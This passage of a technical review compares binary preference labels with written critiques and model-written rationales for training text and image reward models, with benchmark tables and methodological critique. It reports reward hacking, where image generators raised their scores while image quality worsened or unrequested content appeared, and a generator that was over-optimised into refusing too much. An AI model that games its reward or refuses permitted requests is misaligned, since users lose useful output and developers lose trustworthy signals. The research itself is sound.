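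The developers compared several training methods on two backbones. They scored each method by its average pairwise accuracy on seven benchmarks of text answers, six of which RM-NLHF also used.

| Training | Pairs used | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 62.9% | 63.1% |
| GRPO with labels only | 60,000 | 65.9% | 67.4% |
| Matching reward from Wang, Liu and colleagues | 12,000 | 65.9% | 66.6% |
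| RM-NLHF | 60,000 | 66.3% | 67.2% |
| EnGRICH | 60,000 | 69.2% | 70.3% |

EnGRICH beat training on labels alone by about 3 points on both backbones, while RM-NLHF beat it by 0.3 points on one and trailed it by 0.2 on the other. A rival team ran this test with a third as many human critiques, so the result doesn't refute RM-NLHF's 2-point gain in the original study, but it suggests that the gain is fragile.

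The matching reward did about as well with 12,000 pairs as labels did with 60,000, at least on Qwen3-4B. A pair with a critique may be as useful as several without, or extra labels may stop helping after the first 12,000. Training on only the labels of those 12,000 pairs would have tested the second explanation.

Removing parts of EnGRICH shows where its gain comes from. These are averages of the published Gemma3-12B scores:

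| Version | Average accuracy | Correct verdicts with unsound critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 70.3% | 17% |
| No second attempts | 69.3% | 20% |
| No process reward | 68.2% | 26% |
| Rubric used only on pairs with human critiques | 67.4% | 22% |
| Rubric generator fixed after learning from human critiques | 66.7% | 23% |

The last version, whose rubric generator learned only from human critiques, is less accurate than GRPO with labels only. The generator improved the verdicts only when it kept training during reinforcement learning, with higher rewards for rubrics that gave higher scores to critiques with correct verdicts. Much of the gain in accuracy therefore depends on labels as well as critiques.

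The critiques did contribute, since accuracy rose as the developers increased the number of human critiques from zero to 3,000, 6,000 and 12,000 with all 60,000 labels held constant. However, Qwen3.7-Max had turned those critiques into rubrics, and none of the versions above tests rubrics that it wrote without seeing a human critique. Some of the benefit may therefore come from the large model instead of the people.

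EnGRICH was also better for training a generator. A 4-billion-parameter generator scored 84.8% on an instruction-following test before training, 83.7% after training with the label-only reward model, 84.1% with RM-NLHF and 87.1% with EnGRICH.

### The case for more labels

Labels are much easier to collect than critiques, so the alternative is to use many more of them. Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *MSRL*, did this for a reward model that judges generated images and videos as well as text. They had few multimodal preference pairs and collected no new multimodal judgements, so they first trained the model on 400,000 pairs of text answers, using reinforcement learning with an outcome reward. They then trained it on 20,000 multimodal pairs with captions in place of the images and videos, and finally on 20,000 pairs with the real images and videos.

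The table compares the result with two ordinary reward models trained on the same multimodal pairs. All three have the same 8-billion-parameter backbone.

| Outputs judged | Scalar | Generative | MSRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text answers about images (VL-RewardBench) | 64.3% | 66.6% | 75.9% |
| Text answers about videos | 74.5% | 80.6% | 85.5% |
| Generated images | 72.3% | 70.2% | 75.7% |
| Generated videos (GenAI-Bench) | 70.3% | 68.3% | 81.4% |
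| Generated videos (VideoGen-RewardBench) | 76.4% | 78.2% | 80.1% |

Judging skill learned from text evidently carries over to visual output, although MSRL beats the scalar model by only 3.4 points on generated images. This is more encouraging than Jin and colleagues' finding that a model trained on text answers about images did poorly on generated images. The difference is that MSRL finishes with some training on visual output.

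Accuracy on VL-RewardBench fell from 75.9% to 68.8% without the text stage and to 72.6% without the final multimodal stage. Both tests used text answers about images, so they don't show which stage helped most on generated images.

MSRL does not isolate the effect of labels, because before reinforcement learning the model learned to write its reasoning from 40,000 HelpSteer3 examples with explanations. The version without the text stage also skipped these examples, so some of its 7-point loss may come from missing the explanations. Still, the 400,000 pairs contributed only labels. The researchers had synthetic rationales for these pairs but did not use them, because they had found that training a model to imitate rationales at large scale generalised less well than reinforcement learning.

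### Critics that learn from choices about images

In *Beyond Reward Scoring* (October 2026), Zou, Hong and colleagues also trained critics without human critiques. Their method, PrefMind, starts with two copies of the same model, a generator and a critic. The training data is 39,369 pairs of text answers about images, each labeled with the answer people preferred.

For each pair of answers, the critic writes a critique and chooses an answer. The generator reads the critique, but not the choice, then writes its own critique and makes its own choice. The critic reads the generator's critique and chooses again. Each correct choice earns 1 and each wrong one loses 1, with adjustments when the discussion changes the critic's choice from wrong to right or from right to wrong. If the generator's choice and the critic's final choice are both right, the generator writes an improved version of the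 preferred answer and earns a further reward if the critic prefers the new version.

This reward doesn't check the reasons in a critique, so a model can still be rewarded for a lucky choice. This happens less often because the models see every pair in both orders and earn a bonus only if they are right both times. Suppose a model has a sound critique for a share *s* of pairs and guesses independently each time on the rest. The share of bonuses that go to guesses is then (1 − *s*)/(1 + 3*s*), which at *s* = 0.5 is one fifth, compared with one third if the model saw each pair only once. The bonus doesn't help against a shortcut that gives the same choice in both orders, such as always preferring the longer answer.

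Zou and colleagues compared the generators on eight measures of text answers about images, most of them scored by GPT-4.1:

| Training | 2 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.9 | 70.9 | 72.9 |
| Reinforcement learning with GRPO | 61.3 | 70.5 | 71.3 |
| Reinforcement learning with PPO, an older algorithm | 59.2 | 72.0 | 74.7 |
| PrefMind | 59.3 | 73.3 | 76.4 |

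PrefMind did best at the two larger sizes, even though a scalar reward model trained on the same data predicted human choices better than PrefMind's critic did. At 4 billion parameters, GRPO clearly over-optimised. On one safety test, the share of effective answers fell from 92% to 24%, apparently because the generator learned to refuse too much.

Zou and colleagues suggest that PrefMind's generator learned the reasons behind people's preferences, but they didn't compare its critiques with anything people had written. Correct choices are weak evidence of sound reasons, as the guessing formula shows. The generator also practised improving answers that people had already preferred, which could account for much of the gain. The discussion had mixed results, because the critic's final choices were less accurate than its first ones during training.

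### People's ratings of critiques of edited images

The direct evidence for rewarding agreement with human critiques comes from work on text, and largely from one dataset, HelpSteer3. This dataset supplied the human critiques for RM-NLHF, EnGRICH and the experiments by Wang, Liu and colleagues, and the human reviews for R-Align.

*ReasonEdit* is the closest equivalent for visual output. Nine models wrote 113,898 critiques of edited images, and trained annotators rated each critique from 1 to 5 for logic, accuracy and usefulness. The developers discarded the ratings of one annotator who gave nearly everything high marks. This left four people's ratings of every critique on all three criteria, about 1.37 million in total. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model to predict these ratings. Its predictions had rank correlations with the human ratings of 0.90 for logic, 0.93 for accuracy and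 0.94 for usefulness, compared with 0.84 to 0.87 for Gemini 3 Flash.

The developers then used the predicted ratings as a process reward for a separate model that critiques edited images, with a weight of 0.4 on accuracy and 0.3 on each of the others. They added this stage because the model's judgements had been harsher than people's. The reward doesn't depend on matching a human critique, so a critique can earn full reward for identifying a real fault that no annotator would have mentioned.

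Ratings give less guidance than human critiques about what a critique should contain. If a critique of the cup and book praises the colours but overlooks the bent handle, an annotator can rate its usefulness 2 out of 5, but that score doesn't identify the handle as the problem. A human critique would include that detail, which could become a key point in an EnGRICH rubric. Testing this approach on images would also require a verifier that can tell whether the handle is bent.

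## Generating explanations from existing binary choices

Most image preference datasets contain choices but no comments. Asking people to explain hundreds of thousands of old choices would be expensive, and many would no longer remember their reasons. A model can write the explanations instead. Ye and colleagues' critic models judged text answers without seeing which one people had preferred. For images, *RationalRewards* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives a large model the human choice and asks it to explain that choice. A smaller model then learns to write such explanations for new images without seeing a human choice.

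### From a label to a rationale

The large teacher model is Qwen3-VL-32B, and the smaller student model is Qwen3-VL-8B. The data consists of 50,000 pairs of generated images and 30,000 pairs of edited images. In the example of the cup and the book, the starting record contains only the prompt, the two images and the label "B".

1. The teacher receives all of this, including a hint that people preferred B. It scores both images from 1 to 4 on fit to the prompt and on physical and visual quality, and justifies each score. It might give A 2 for fit because the colours are swapped and 4 for quality, and give B 4 for fit and 2.5 for quality because of the handle. It then sums up in favour of B.
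2. The teacher reads this rationale again without the label and names the preferred image. If it answers "B", the rationale stays. If it answers "A" or "tie", the researchers drop it. About 72% of rationales survive.
3. The teacher scores each image separately, with the surviving rationale as a hint that it must not mention. The student needs these examples because it will later have to judge single images.
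4. The student learns to write both the comparisons and the single-image critiques, without the label or the hint.

Wang and colleagues describe step 2 as a way to reject hallucinations, but their published prompt for it contains only the user's request and the rationale, which includes a winner for each quality. The prompt doesn't include the images. A rationale with praise for B's "perfectly formed handle" would pass even if that description was wrong, because it favours the right image. The filter can remove rationales that favour the wrong image or neither image, but it can't check their descriptions against the images.

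The procedure also doesn't check whether the separate scores in step 3 agree with the human choice. When the finished model trains a generator, the reward is the average of its scores, which is 3 for A and 3.25 for B. If the bent handle lowered B's quality score to 1.5, B's average would be 2.75, and training would favour images like A. The person who chose B gave more weight to the colours, but the average weights both scores equally.

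### The variational objective

Let *x* be the prompt and images, *y* the human choice and *z* a rationale. The student first writes *z* and then predicts *y*. Its overall probability of predicting the human choice is a sum over every rationale it could write, which is too many to compute. Wang and colleagues therefore work with a lower bound:

log P(*y* | *x*) ≥ E_q[log P(*y* | *x*, *z*)] − KL(q(*z* | *x*, *y*) ‖ P(*z* | *x*)).

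Here q is the distribution of rationales that the teacher generates when given the human choice, and E_q is the average over those rationales. The prediction term, E_q[log P(*y* | *x*, *z*)], is high when the rationales make the human choice easy to predict. The KL term is a penalty that measures how far q is from the distribution of rationales the student would generate without the choice. It is zero if the two distributions are the same.

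Suppose the student writes one of two rationales about the cup and the book. With probability 0.6 it writes about the swapped colours and then picks B 95% of the time. With probability 0.4 it writes about the handle and then picks B 10% of the time. Its overall probability of picking B is 0.61, and the natural logarithm of that is −0.49. The teacher is given the answer and always writes about the colours, so the prediction term is log 0.95, or −0.05, the penalty is log(1/0.6), or 0.51, and the bound is −0.05 − 0.51 = −0.56. If training raises the student's probability of writing about the colours to 0.9, the bound rises to −0.16 and the probability of picking B rises to about 0.87.

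The filter in step 2 removes rationales that lead to the wrong choice, which raises the prediction term, although it uses the teacher's predictions in place of the student's. Training the student on the remaining rationales reduces the penalty. Because the teacher's rationales are fixed by then, this training is the same as ordinary training to reproduce text.

The bound favours any rationale that predicts the choice, whether or not it was the person's reason. Wang and colleagues state that they use "explanatory" in this sense. The teacher would write the same rationale whether someone picked B for its lighting or for its colours.

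### Comparison with scalar models and the teacher

Wang and colleagues tested the finished model, also called RationalRewards, on Multimodal RewardBench 2 and GenAI-Bench. Multimodal RewardBench 2 has 1,000 expert-labelled pairs for each of its four tasks, but only image generation and image editing are relevant here. GenAI-Bench has about 1,700 pairs of generated images and 900 pairs of edited images.

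| Reward model | RewardBench 2, generated | RewardBench 2, edited | GenAI-Bench, generated | GenAI-Bench, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 59.4% | 61.7% | 55.1% | 50.1% |
| Teacher | 64.1% | 67.3% | 66.9% | 76.3% |
| Student after plain distillation | 57.4% | 65.6% | 59.3% | 62.8% |
| RationalRewards | 64.2% | 70.3% | 69.8% | 80.1% |
| EditReward (scalar) | – | 67.2% | – | 65.7% |
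| HPSv3 (scalar) | 60.2% | – | 70.8% | – |

Wang and colleagues left HPSv3 out of their comparison, so its scores come from *Think Before You Score*. They report that RationalRewards beats all open scalar models by a wide margin, but HPSv3 is a point ahead on generated images in GenAI-Bench. *RubricRM* reports that PickScore also reaches 70.0% there. The case for RationalRewards is stronger on edited images, where it beats EditReward on both benchmarks after training on 30,000 of the 200,000 pairs in EditReward's dataset.

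In plain distillation, the student learned to copy the teacher's judgements without any human labels. RationalRewards scored higher than the distilled model by 6.8 points on generated images in Multimodal RewardBench 2 and by 17.3 points on edited images in GenAI-Bench. Wang and colleagues conclude that the rationales, and not just access to a larger teacher, produced the gain. But RationalRewards also used 80,000 human choices that the distilled model never received, so the comparison measures the combined effect of the choices and the rationales.

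The researchers don't report results for the same 8-billion-parameter backbone trained on the same choices without rationales, either as a scalar model or as a generative model that writes only a verdict, so the effect of the rationales can't be isolated. HPSv3 shows that a scalar model of similar size can do well when trained only on choices, though it needed more than a million of them.

### The best scores on Multimodal RewardBench 2

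Newer reward models have overtaken RationalRewards. These are among the highest scores reported by October 2026:

| Model | Generated images | Edited images |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.4% | 74.9% |
| Qwen3.5, 397 billion parameters | 72.7% | 73.7% |
| RubricRM, 9 billion parameters | 72.0% | 75.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.8% | 71.7% |
| RationalRewards, 8 billion parameters | 64.2% | 70.3% |

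With 1,000 pairs per task, each score has a margin of error of about 3 points, so the order of the top three is uncertain. *RubricRM* reports the same two scores for Gemini 3.1 Pro as Wang and colleagues do for Gemini 3 Pro, so one of the names is probably wrong. The comparison leaves out the strongest proprietary models of late 2026. *Think Before You Score* reports 67.9% on generated images for its own 9-billion-parameter model, but that figure excludes pairs that the model scored equally.

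RubricRM, which has separate versions for generated and edited images, was trained on rationales made in much the same way. The developers gave the teacher model the human choice before it wrote the weighted qualities and scores, and they dropped any example whose weighted total favoured the image the human had rejected. Training on these rationales raised the 9-billion-parameter backbone from 66.9% to 70.3% on generated images and from 64.4% to 73.8% on edited ones.

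Reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for reproducing the teacher's score differences on each quality then added 1.7 and 1.6 points. The teacher's text thus served the same purpose as human critiques in RM-NLHF. The developers warn that the resulting weights and scores are not "guaranteed causal explanations" of a decision.

### Where the added information comes from

The annotator supplies one label whether or not a model explains it later. Let *W* be the person's actual reason. The teacher writes its rationale *Z* from the prompt and images *X* and the choice *Y*, with no other access to the person, so

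I(*W*; *Z* | *X*, *Y*) = 0.

As in Just and colleagues' experiments, the rationale contains no further information about the person's own reason, but it adds what the teacher had already learned about recognising swapped colours and about what people usually dislike. The label determines which of these things the teacher writes about. For example, a label showing that A lost steers the teacher towards flaws in A.

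The labels matter too. RationalRewards beats its teacher by about 3 to 4 points on three of the four measures above, which would be hard to do by copying the teacher alone. In Yang and colleagues' experiment on edited images, by contrast, showing GPT-5 the human score before it wrote a critique added only about a point, probably because their reward model also learned directly from the human choices through its scoring layer. The student in RationalRewards learns about the choices only through the teacher's text, so showing them to the teacher matters much more.

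This makes labelling errors harder to spot. If someone clicks on A by mistake, the teacher may write that B's broken handle outweighs its correct colours. That rationale would pass the filter, and the student would learn a plausible argument for the wrong choice.

The filter could also remove some of the most useful choices. A label adds the most to the student's training when it contradicts the choice the teacher would have made without it, but in those cases the teacher is also most likely to generate a rationale for the other image despite the hint. Wang and colleagues list this as a common reason for rejection. They don't report how many of the surviving rationales support a label that contradicts the teacher's own choice.

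A person could fill this gap by mentioning the lighting in a comment. The reasons people give aren't fully reliable either, as Wu's experiment with swapped answers showed, but they can contain information that the image and label don't.

### Reward hacking by image generators

Wang and colleagues trained generators with DiffusionNFT, an algorithm that makes several images for each prompt and moves the generator towards the high-scoring ones and away from the rest. They compared RationalRewards with MultiReward, a scalar reward from earlier work on this algorithm, and with using the teacher as a judge. The table shows results on UniGenBench++, a test of how well images follow prompts.

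| Generator | Before training | MultiReward | Teacher as judge | RationalRewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 61.0 | 60.1 | 64.6 | 67.9 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 60.7 | 59.6 | 62.7 | 65.8 |
| Qwen-Image | 78.4 | 75.6 | 79.6 | 81.1 |

(These are averages of the ten published category scores. The published overall scores match the averages for the untrained generators, but are up to 4.8 points too high for most of the trained ones. The correction shrinks the gain for Stable Diffusion from 9.9 points to 5.1, but doesn't change which reward did best.)

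MultiReward made all three generators worse. When Qwen-Image was trained against a scalar reward, its reward kept rising while its pictures visibly deteriorated, which is reward hacking. With RationalRewards, the reward and the benchmark scores rose together, though Stable Diffusion's score for rendering text fell from 15.2 to 10.1.

Kao, Huo and colleagues (2026) give an example of reward hacking in *AutoRubric-T2I*. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium against HPSv3 for 500 steps, then prompted it for a conical chef's hat hidden behind a round snowball. The generator added a person the prompt didn't mention, and HPSv3 still gave the picture a high score. This fits Mannering and colleagues' finding that HPSv3 gives higher scores to attractive faces.

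### Does having to give reasons prevent it?

Wang and colleagues argue that a reward model is harder to fool if it has to justify its scores, because it can't easily raise a score without visible evidence. But the generator receives only the average score, and nothing in training checks the justification. The generator could still get a higher score by producing images that lead the reward model to write mistaken praise.

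Their own results for image editing count against the argument in its simple form. EditReward gives a score without reasons, while they class the teacher as a reasoning judge. The two did about equally well as rewards:

| Editor and benchmark | Before training | EditReward | Teacher as judge | RationalRewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 Kontext, ImgEdit | 3.52 | 3.66 | 3.67 | 3.84 |
| FLUX.1 Kontext, GEdit-Bench | 6.51 | 6.88 | 6.82 | 7.37 |
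| Qwen-Image-Edit, ImgEdit | 4.27 | 4.25 | 4.25 | 4.38 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit, GEdit-Bench | 7.56 | 7.77 | 7.79 | 8.29 |

RationalRewards did better than both, so training on preferences seems to matter at least as much as writing reasons. EditReward also improved the editors on three of the four measures and barely changed the fourth, so a scalar reward doesn't always make images worse.

Experiments with judges that write no reasons support the same conclusion. *UniWorld-V2* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained image editors using ordinary multimodal models as judges, which gave a score immediately. With a 3-billion-parameter judge, the edited images drifted away from the originals. A 7-billion-parameter judge reduced this drift and raised Qwen-Image-Edit's score on GEdit-Bench from 7.54 to 7.66, and a 32-billion-parameter judge raised it to 7.74. A larger judge therefore reduced hacking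 without written reasoning. Su and colleagues' CrossPairs also stopped a generator from getting worse while keeping a scalar reward.

Researchers also track how much the rewards vary among images made for the same prompt, but they disagree about what to look for. Li, Liu and colleagues treat a rapid fall in variation as a sign of hacking, while Wang and colleagues present a gradual fall as a strength of RationalRewards. Measuring this variation is evidently a poor substitute for looking at the images. In *Think Before You Score*, it fell by 15% with the developers' own reward model and by 51% with a rival, yet the two trained editors scored 4.52 and 4.51 on ImgEdit.

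The evidence therefore supports RationalRewards as a better reward than the scalar models it was tested against, but doesn't show that the reasons made it better. Testing that would require comparing it with a scalar model that has the same backbone and training pairs, and having people judge the generators' images at several points during training. Wang and colleagues illustrate the decline with examples but don't measure it with human ratings.

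### Critiquing an image and revising the prompt

A written critique can also improve an image without changing the generator. RationalRewards scores the first image and writes a revised prompt. If any score is below 3, the generator makes a new image from the revised prompt. For image B of the cup and book, the low score for quality would lead to a new image from a prompt such as "a red cup with a smooth handle attached at the top and bottom, to the left of a blue book".

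Wang and colleagues compared this loop with reinforcement learning and with PromptEnhance, which rewrites the prompt before any image exists. These are the results on PICA-Bench, a test of physically realistic edits:

| Editor | Original prompt | Rewritten before generation | Reinforcement learning | Critique and revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 Kontext | 41.1 | 45.3 | 44.3 | 48.1 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit | 49.7 | 51.0 | 54.1 | 55.7 |

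Rewriting the prompt without seeing the first image brought 60% of the loop's gain for FLUX.1 Kontext, but only about 20% for Qwen-Image-Edit. Seeing the image therefore seems to help, although a different model wrote the revisions made without it. Some of the loop's gain may also come from making a second attempt when the first image is poor. The researchers didn't test a simple retry with the original prompt, although retrying had produced most of the improvement in Scheurer and colleagues' text summaries.

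The loop also scored higher than reinforcement learning on ImgEdit, by 4.01 to 3.84 for FLUX.1 Kontext and 4.43 to 4.38 for Qwen-Image-Edit. The paper's abstract presents the loop as an alternative to reinforcement learning, but its discussion of ImgEdit says that the loop was applied to editors already trained with reinforcement learning. If so, those scores don't show that revising prompts can replace training.

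Each critique takes about 0.4 seconds, plus the time to make a second image. Reinforcement learning needs more compute at the start, about 384 GPU-hours for each generator, but adds none when generating later images.

Wang and colleagues suggest that generators can already make better images than they do from ordinary prompts. They acknowledge another possibility, that any model would benefit from the extra detail.

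### Preferences as weighted rules

RationalRewards writes a new explanation for each image. Kao and colleagues instead look for about 20 written rules that explain choices across a whole dataset. They start with 256 pairs. Gemini 3 Flash sees the images and the winner, explains the choice, and extracts rules that could apply to other images. A judge model then answers whether each image satisfies each rule. The rule's score, *sⱼ*, is the probability that the judge gives to "yes", and the reward is a weighted sum:

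*r* = Σ *wⱼsⱼ*.

The weights are the ones that minimise

λ Σ |*wⱼ*| − Σ log σ(*r*(chosen) − *r*(rejected)),

where the second sum runs over the human choices. (The paper leaves out the minus sign, without which the loss would favour the rejected images.) The second part is the familiar Bradley-Terry loss. The first part, weighted by λ, penalises large weights and pushes those of redundant rules to zero. After each fit, Gemini studies 16 pairs that the rules rank wrongly and proposes new rules. The process runs for ten rounds.

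One published set of rules gives a weight of 0.78 to including every detail in the prompt and 0.44 to avoiding stray artefacts and "melting" features. Suppose the judge's probabilities of "yes" for those two rules are 0.2 and 0.9 for image A, and 0.9 and 0.4 for image B. The rewards from these rules are then 0.55 for A and 0.88 for B, which gives B a 58% chance of being chosen. Human choices determine how much colours count relative to drawing in this method, whereas RationalRewards uses a plain average.

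Using these rules, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 62.5% on generated images in Multimodal RewardBench 2. Without them, it scored 26.5% when rating images separately, but most of that difference comes from ties. If a tie counts as half a point, its score without rules was 58.0%, so the gain is 4.5 points. The rules helped Gemini 3 Flash, a stronger judge, less. It scored 70.8% when comparing pairs directly and 71.4% with the better of two sets of rules.

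The rules don't replace large preference datasets when the aim is to predict a particular group's taste. HPSv3 scored 74.0% on its own test set, compared with 63.9% for Qwen3-VL-8B with rules learned from the same source. The figure of 256 pairs is slightly misleading, because an existing reward model helped to select them and the researchers used further pairs to choose the best round.

The rules did better than HPSv3 as a reward for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. On short prompts in UniGenBench++, the generator's score rose from 61.0 to 62.7 with the rules but fell to 58.8 with HPSv3. On TIIF, another prompt-following test, it rose from 65.3 to 71.6 with the rules and to 68.8 with HPSv3.

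Thirty people also chose the best of four images for each of 20 prompts. They picked the image from the generator trained with the rules 44.8% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. This evidence is useful because it doesn't depend on an AI judge, although 20 prompts is a small sample. The method is slow because each image needs 20 passes through the judge, roughly 20 times the computation of a scalar model of similar size.

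Anyone can read the rules, but their weights are harder to interpret. In the set above, realistic lighting and colour has the highest weight, 1.52, while including all the main subjects has a weight of only 0.10. People don't necessarily care 15 times as much about lighting, because other rules also cover missing objects, so the weight is split between them, and a rule that almost every image satisfies can't explain many choices.

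In another set, learned from Pick-a-Pic with a larger judge, the top rule concerns the texture of well-known objects, "such as the brushed stainless steel of a DeLorean". The weights show which of a judge's answers predict people's choices but, like the teacher's rationales, don't record why people made those choices.

### When reasoning makes a judge less accurate

One objection to this approach, raised by Li, Liu and colleagues, is that a model writing a long explanation may focus on its own words and miss small details in the image. They compared four ways of getting a score for edited images from a multimodal model, and checked which agreed best with people's choices. The model either gave the score immediately or reasoned first. In each case, the researchers used either the number it wrote or the average of all possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gave to each.

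| Score | Without reasoning | With reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| The number the model writes | 60.8% | 62.4% |
| Average weighted by probability | 74.7% | 63.4% |

Reasoning cost the weighted average 11.3 points, but it made the written number slightly more accurate. If the text had distracted the model from the image, both scores should have suffered. (The difference of 1.6 points for the written number is small, since the percentages fit a test of only 194 pairs.)

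A simpler explanation is that reasoning makes the model concentrate its probability on a single score, which hides small differences between edits. Suppose the model is 60% sure that one edit deserves a 4 and 40% sure that it deserves a 5, while for another edit it is 80% sure of a 4 and 20% sure of a 5. The weighted averages are 4.4 and 4.2, so the first edit wins. If the model first writes that each edit is good but has a minor flaw, it may then put almost all of its probability on 4 for both, making the averages nearly equal. Li, Liu and colleagues mention that reasoning can skew the distribution of scores, but they attribute the loss of accuracy to distraction and don't test either explanation.

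If reasoning distracts the judge, the judge should write less. If reasoning makes the scores too coarse, the judge can keep its reasons but needs a finer score, such as the decimal scores in RationalRewards or the probability of "yes" that Kao and colleagues use for each rule. The experiment also used a model that had not been trained as a judge. In *R1-Reward*, which judges text answers, written analysis became much more useful after reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for correct verdicts.

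## Designing a fair comparison

A fair test of binary choices against written feedback requires reward models that differ only in the type of feedback used to train them. Most experiments so far have also changed something else.

### What else can differ

| What can differ | How to hold it fixed |
|---|---|
| Outputs judged | Use the same prompts and the same pairs of outputs in both arms. |
| Annotators | Assign people from one pool at random, with the same training and tools. |
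| Time or money | Time every judgement and give both arms the same total. |
| Number of examples | Use the same number of pairs, or test both arms at several sizes. |
| Backbone | Start both arms from the same saved weights. |
| Loss | Use the same loss for the same labels, and give each arm equal effort in tuning. |
| Help from a stronger model | Give both arms the same help, or add an arm with the help but no human comments. |
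| Computation at test time | Set the same length limit and number of attempts, and supply no outside critiques. |

No single comparison can hold all eight constant. For example, writing a comment takes longer than clicking a preference, so two arms with equal numbers of examples will differ in annotation time.

The outputs being judged can affect a result regardless of the type of feedback. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li and colleagues trained scoring layers on equal numbers of pairs of text answers about images. The layers learned more from pairs the researchers had mined automatically than from pairs in a curated dataset. If an experiment takes its comments from one dataset and its choices from another, a difference like this could be mistaken for an effect of the feedback type.

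Annotators' access to outside information also matters. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) compared three ways of collecting human preferences between text answers. The reward model improved by 0.4 points when annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, by 1.1 points when they also saw a language model's notes on the task, and by 3.2 points when they could also use search engines and strong language models. Someone writing a careful comment may look up things that someone clicking quickly would not, which would improve the label as well as adding text.

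The three groups in that experiment judged different sets of pairs, so the developers first trained a reward model on each set and confirmed that the results were within 0.6 points of each other. This check is useful whenever groups can't share pairs. The 0.7-point difference between the first two groups is weak evidence, because results from the different sets varied by almost as much.

Help from a stronger model is the hardest factor to match, because developers often use one to expand, interpret or write the comments. Wang and colleagues say that RationalRewards needs 10 to 20 times less preference data, and they attribute this to the teacher model's existing knowledge. Such a saving is weak evidence about the value of written feedback from people.

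### Equal examples, equal time and equal cost

Suppose an annotator needs 15 seconds to choose between two images and another 60 seconds to write a comment, and that people who write useful comments earn twice as much per hour as people who only choose. A pair with both a choice and a comment then takes as long as 5 choices alone and costs as much as 10.

| Basis of comparison | Pairs with comments | Plain choices | Question it answers |
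|---|---|---|---|
| Equal examples | 10,000 | 10,000 | What does a comment add to a choice on the same pair? |
| Equal annotation time | 10,000 | 50,000 | How should these annotators spend their hours? |
| Equal cost | 10,000 | 100,000 | What should a developer with a fixed budget buy? |

Comments could do better than binary choices when the number of examples is equal and worse when the cost is equal, and both results would be correct. Comparing equal numbers of examples suits research on how reward models learn, and developers who have few outputs to judge. Comparing equal annotation time, as Wu and colleagues did in the Apple designer study, suits a team whose annotators are already on the payroll. An equal-cost comparison has to include the price of generating extra images and any fees for a model that processes the comments.

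How much longer it takes to comment than to compare also varies by task. Commenting on a screen took Apple's designers about seven times as long as ranking two screens, while commenting on a text summary took Scheurer and colleagues' annotators three times as long as choosing between two. A result found by giving both methods equal annotation time may therefore hold for one kind of output but not another.

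### HelpSteer2-Preference: ratings, choices and justifications on the same answers

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) matched the data for ratings and choices unusually well. For each prompt, annotators saw two text answers and rated both on a five-point scale for helpfulness and four other qualities. They then chose the better answer, marked it as slightly better, better or much better, and wrote a justification. They couldn't declare a tie, but they could reject both answers as invalid.

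Three to five people judged most pairs. The researchers kept the three most similar judgements of each pair, then dropped pairs where these three still differed widely or averaged out to no preference. This left 7,118 pairs and raised agreement between annotators, measured by kappa, from 0.49 to 0.88. The researchers built all the reward models on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and tested them on RewardBench.

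| Training signal | Type of reward model | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | Scalar | 93.0% |
| Choices | Scalar | 91.5% |
| Choices with strength of preference | Scalar | 92.7% |
| Ratings first, then choices with strength | Scalar | 93.7% |
| Choices | Generative, verdict only | 90.0% |
| Choices with justifications | Generative, justification then verdict | 88.1% |

Ratings and choices did equally well when the loss for choices took into account how strongly annotators preferred one answer. The best version multiplied the Bradley-Terry loss for each pair by 1, 2 or 3, depending on that strength. With the ordinary loss, ratings would have appeared 1.5 points better, and a reader might have attributed the gap to the choices rather than the loss. The two signals also complemented each other. When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently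 preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases.

The last two rows show why an experiment should separate the effect of the type of reward model from the effect of the type of feedback. If the researchers had compared only a scalar model trained on choices (91.5%) with a generative model trained on justifications (88.1%), they would have found a gap of 3.4 points. Switching to a generative model accounts for 1.5 of those points, and adding the justifications accounts for the other 1.9.

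Even the 1.9-point difference doesn't show that written reasons are worse in general. The model trained on justifications scored higher than the verdict-only model on difficult chat questions, 82.2% to 80.0%, and Wang and colleagues consider this category the closest to their training data. It trailed most on mathematics and coding, 84.9% to 90.9%. Perhaps justifications of general answers taught it a style of argument that doesn't suit checking a proof or a program.

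The researchers warn that a larger dataset, another subject or more structured instructions could change the result. The model also learned only to imitate the justifications, without the reinforcement learning that RM-NLHF used.

Having the same people rate the answers and then choose between them removes differences between annotators, but it also hides some of the difference between the methods. Their choices probably followed their ratings more closely than a fresh group's would have. The correlation between the strength of preference and the difference in helpfulness ratings was 0.90. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, where different people did the two tasks, ratings and choices often contradicted each other.

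### Six kinds of simulated feedback

Simulation can match the arms more closely than any study with people. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, worked with ten simulated environments in which a program controls a walking robot, a robot arm or a car. Each environment has a known true reward, which the researchers used to generate six kinds of feedback on short clips of behaviour:

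- **Ratings:** a score from 1 to 10 for a clip.
- **Comparisons:** the better of two clips, leaving out pairs with very similar rewards.
- **Demonstrations:** a clip of an expert program, which the reward model learns to prefer to random behaviour.
- **Corrections:** an expert's clip from the same starting point, kept only if it beats the original.
- **Descriptions:** a group of similar moments, with their average reward.
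- **Descriptive preferences:** the better of two such groups.

The researchers trained each reward model on 10,000 examples of one kind, then trained a new controller against it. They repeated the whole process with five datasets and random seeds.

Descriptions and descriptive preferences generally gave the best controllers, although demonstrations did best for a swimming robot. Other kinds of feedback matched or beat comparisons across the environments. Averaging the six reward models did as well as the best single kind of feedback for one running robot, but no better than the average kind for a walking robot.

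These results give reason to doubt that comparisons are always best, but they are poor evidence about written comments. A "description" in this study is a number attached to a point in the space of positions and actions. It contains no language, so the reward model can't misinterpret it and the annotator can't leave anything out.

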